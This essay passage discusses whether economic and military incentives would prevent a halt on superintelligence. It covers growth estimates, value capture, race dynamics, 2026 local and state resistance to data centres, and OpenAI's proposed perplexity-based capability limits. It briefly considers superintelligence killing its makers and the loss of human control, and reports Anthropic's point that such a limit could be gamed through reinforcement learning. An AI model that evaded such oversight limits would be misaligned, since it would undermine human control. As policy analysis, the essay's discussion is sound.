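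*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, suggests that the gains from AI could be limited, because essential tasks that remain hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, however good machines become at the rest. Suppose AI makes one set of tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks used to take up a share s of all spending. If one kind of work can only partly substitute for another, which is commonly represented by an elasticity of substitution of one half, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If s is a third, output rises by half and no further.

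Daron Acemoglu was more sceptical still in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that companies would find it profitable to automate about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, saving about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, which with some extra investment might raise output by around 1%.

The next table applies these three views to the American economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year. The baseline assumption is that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year, to about $37 trillion in the tenth year.

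| View of AI | Extra output in the tenth year | Multiple of the $250 billion from nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | About $370 billion | About 1.5 |
| A third of spending automated, the rest unchanged | About $18 trillion | 70 |
| Growth of 30% a year for ten years | About $380 trillion | 1,500 |

The top row is a lower bound, because Acemoglu was forecasting the use of systems like those of the early 2020s, and a superintelligence that could do nearly every mental task would hardly be limited to 4.6% of them. The bottom row is three times what the world now produces, and shortages of energy, land or materials might well prevent it. So the ratio could be anywhere from less than two to more than a thousand. A figure in the tens seems a sensible guess for AI that automates most office work, and even that would put superintelligence well outside the range of the historical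 cases.

### Who would collect the gains

About 80% of the $250 billion in the nuclear estimate is the value of early deaths avoided, and another 12% is climate damage avoided. Utilities could not charge for either, so only the direct saving of $16 billion could motivate them.

It is unclear who could capture the value, and Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the historical cases show strong resistance to temptation. Korzekwa could not tell whether the temptation in those cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

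Governments can also be tempted by a technology's public benefits, even when it offers no private profit. Korzekwa points out that this is why they pay for solar panels and obesity research. A government that cared about clean air had a reason to build reactors even if no utility would profit from them. Germany's government closed its reactors anyway, but it may not have felt much of that temptation either, because the public debate there largely ignored air pollution.

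AI companies can charge for each subscription and each piece of work, and Korzekwa expected them to collect their gains more easily than reactor builders could. How much they would keep is uncertain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations and prices fell, so customers got nearly all the rest.

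If AI companies kept 2% of an extra $18 trillion, they would collect $360 billion a year, more than twenty times the direct saving from nuclear power. If they kept 2% of the $370 billion that Acemoglu's estimate implies, they would collect about $7 billion, which would not justify spending $800 billion a year. Investors must therefore expect AI to be far more valuable than Acemoglu does, or expect AI companies to keep a much larger share than innovators usually do.

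AI companies have some grounds for expecting a larger share of the gains. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, and the owner of a superintelligence could keep the profits from using it to design drugs or run other businesses, rather than selling access to it. But several companies are selling similar models now, and competition could drive prices down as it has in other industries.

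GM seed is the only one of the historical products whose maker had a good way to capture its value, because farmers pay for seed every season. Monsanto still withdrew its applications to plant new crops in the EU. But European farmers were losing less than €1 billion a year in total from forgoing GM crops, so the case shows only that restraint can hold when the value a company could capture is small.

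### Whether a machine that kills its makers is worth anything

All these figures assume that people survive to spend the money. Grace and the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement point out that if superintelligence is lethal, its makers gain nothing. In that case, the correct figure in the last table is zero or an enormous loss.

This would make a halt easier than the historical cases in one respect. Germans had to give up electricity they could have used, whereas a government convinced that superintelligence was lethal would give up nothing by refusing it. Grace compares such cases to how the whole world coordinates to eat hardly any sand. No treaty is needed, because almost nobody wants to eat it and everybody knows this.

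The incentive to build superintelligence depends on what decision-makers believe, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle to halting AI is that people do not understand the threat. They concede that nuclear power was at a disadvantage because it reminded people of bombs, while AI reminds them of helpful tools such as ChatGPT. If they are right about the danger, persuading people of it would do more than any law to remove the temptation to build superintelligence.

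Persuasion may not be enough, however, because developers may doubt the danger. Grace admits that some could be very committed to a mistaken view of it, and a company whose value depends on building more powerful AI has an obvious motive to underestimate it. Doubt can also be reasonable, since no one has built a superintelligence and experts disagree about what it would do.

Others may accept the danger. Grace mentions people who hope that advanced AI will give them very long lives and who dread dying just before it arrives. If someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 400 years with a safe one, and counts only their own years, they gain on average by accepting any risk of immediate death below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years equals 40 years. Most people who cared about their children or later generations would refuse at a much lower risk. But anyone who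 takes this gamble also takes it for everyone else, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to developers.

A developer may also think that refusing would change little. They might believe, for example, that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and be 90% sure that a competitor will build it if they do not. Stopping alone would only reduce the risk from 20% to 18%, and they would give up any chance of profit or of building it more carefully. If five companies all reason like this, all five carry on, even if each would prefer that nobody did. An agreement that stopped all of them would remove the whole 20%, so the belief that keeps companies from stopping on their own is also a reason for a binding halt.

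### Rivals and the fear of military loss

Governments face the same problem with more at stake. None of the three civilian cases offered the quick, overwhelming military advantage that Barnett and colleagues think would defeat any restraint. Countries raced to build a supersonic airliner for prestige and sales. Leaving its reactor idle did not make Austria easier to invade. Germany's closures weakened its security somewhat, because a country with fewer reactors has less to fall back on when Russia cuts off its gas, but other countries' reactors posed no military threat to it.

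Civilian technologies were also easier to restrict because governments were usually restricting someone else. The FAA regulated airlines, and European ministers refused applications from Monsanto. A government that wanted superintelligence for its armed forces would have to restrict itself. France in the 1970s is a discouraging example, because the state both wanted the nuclear reactors and licensed them.

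In game theory, the worst version of this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. Whether superintelligence creates one depends on the beliefs just described. The scores below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country that is choosing.

| | It thinks superintelligence is safe: stop | It thinks superintelligence is safe: build | It thinks superintelligence is lethal: stop | It thinks superintelligence is lethal: build |
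|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stops | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The rival builds | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A country that thinks superintelligence is safe does better by building it whether or not its rival does, even though two such countries would each score 3 if both stopped and only 2 if both built. A country that thinks superintelligence is lethal has no reason to build first. It expects to lose everything if its rival builds, so it will care a great deal about inspecting the rival and pressing it to stop.

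Grace objects that people too readily picture all coordination as a prisoner's dilemma involving every country. The table supports this objection if both governments are convinced of the danger. But real governments would be unsure of the danger and of what the other believes. A government that saw a 10% chance of catastrophe if it built superintelligence, and a large chance of military defeat if it didn't, might reluctantly build it. This fear of defeat is the biggest difference between AI and the historical cases. Even if value capture turned out to be modest and the growth models were wrong, a government might still build superintelligence because it was afraid of being second.

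### Opposition to data centres in 2026

Local resistance to data centres is the best current evidence of whether opposition can restrict AI when the stakes are this high. Data centres need enormous amounts of electricity, and often water for cooling. Their owners keep most of the profit, while neighbours worry about their bills, a harm that voters can easily see.

Resistance to data centers grew very quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted active opposition groups in 49 states, with more than twice as many groups as at the end of 2025. Local governments adopted 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). Several organisations have tried to add up the projects affected. Data Center Watch includes delays (its second-quarter figures are in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*,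 2026), while Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that opposition has stopped (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

| Months of 2026 | Count | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June | Blocked or delayed (TechSpot) | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September | Stopped, by Relae's count (McLaren) | 16 | $64 billion |
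| July to September | Cancelled (Heatmap News) | Not given | About $130 billion |

The two totals for the summer differ by a factor of two. Heatmap News, which surveys officials, regulatory filings and local media, thinks even its own total is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It finds that companies cancelled at least $260 billion of projects between January and September after sustained local opposition, and that opponents are contesting projects worth about $1 trillion. About half of the projects that met opposition this year were cancelled.

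Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects Relae counted, formally rejecting seven and using zoning bans against four. Developers withdrew the other five. In the same quarter of 2025, Relae counted only seven stopped projects (Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

#### The state moratoriums

States were slower to act. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium early in the year, but the governor vetoed it. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). The pause lasts up to a year and covers new projects that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study the effects on the grid, water and air. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that developers of large projects, including data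 centres, were then seeking connections to New York's grid for more than 12,000 megawatts in total.

Texas matters more, because about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there. In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, cited grid reliability when he paused new approvals until officials had audited planned projects (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*, 2026). The pause could delay about 300 large data centres but did not cover many others (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). Abbott extended it to environmental permits in September (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium.

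Newly elected governors in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and New Mexico had also promised to stop or pause construction, and those in New York and Oregon had pledged to extend existing pauses. Stock and Thornton found in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity ...* (2026) that states whose new governors made such promises contain about 40% of planned US data centre capacity. Voters had also approved, or were on course to approve, 46 local measures restricting development, including at least 17 bans on large data centres. Two days after the election, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 6.4%, so investors evidently took the threat seriously.

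Political promises do not always become law. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that 12 of 34 newly elected governors supported a ban or moratorium, but that carrying one out would depend on their legal powers and on legislatures. The new governors had not taken office by early December.

#### Less construction, or construction somewhere else

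Opposition has hardly reduced data centre construction so far. Local bans are holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to bring online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Many of the bans are in towns where nobody had proposed a data centre. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking individual sites. In the twenty states with the most construction, builders have already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027.

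The sums for cancelled projects look more impressive than this because they include spending that would have been spread over several years. It is therefore misleading to subtract $260 billion of cancellations from $800 billion of spending in 2026. A cancellation also stays in the total even if the developer builds the same project at another site. Counts of cancelled projects don't show how often this happens, but spending has kept growing while cancellations have multiplied, which suggests that most of the effect so far has been to move or delay construction.

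The total could fall in 2028. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, but builders have not started most of that capacity. They regard a long freeze on permits in Texas as the largest risk. If several big states froze permits at once, developers might not find enough sites with power elsewhere in the country. Developers could still build abroad, which would spare American opponents the disruption without slowing AI much.

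Even a real drop in data-centre construction would be far from halting AI development, because a company short of computing power can prioritise training its next model and offer less to customers. Few of the moratoriums' supporters are trying to prevent superintelligence. Hinojosa told voters that data centres were "guzzling up" Texas's water and electricity, and wants developers to hire union labour and stop using secrecy agreements. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year can afford to meet many such demands, but spending money would not satisfy a rule against superintelligence.

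The resistance is still important evidence. People with no power over AI companies stopped projects worth tens of billions of dollars, and a Republican governor who had presided over the boom felt obliged to pause it. AI Impacts expected lessons from nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful models needed large facilities that inspectors could easily track. Powerful models currently do need such facilities, and voters have also found them easy to track. But most of the state measures are only months old, and no state has yet kept a moratorium for a year while a neighbouring state visibly got rich by building.

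### The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, two of the people with most to gain from superintelligence, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities. Companies would move each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

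They suggested defining the limit in terms of perplexity, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores mean better predictions. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words.

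Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. The measure would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at long projects without making it better at guessing the next word, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

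The proposal contradicts the strongest claim about incentives, that commercial pressure makes restraint unthinkable. If that were true, the leaders of a company in the race would have little reason to propose restraint, and a competitor would have little reason to publish its figures in reply. The proposal also shows that at least some developers say they regard an uncontrolled superintelligence as worse than none, which is close to what Grace and MIRI have been arguing.

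But a company gives up very little by proposing a limit. The companies have not agreed on what to measure, let alone where to set the limit, and each limit would be lifted once a company had shown adequate safeguards, so the plan would control the pace of development and might never stop it. A leading company may also benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Five European governments declared in 1999 that they would block new GM crops, and they had enough votes to do it, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot block anyone else's model, in China or in the United States. Better evidence would be a company holding back a finished model that it could have sold at a large profit, because the model exceeded a limit that its competitors were also keeping.
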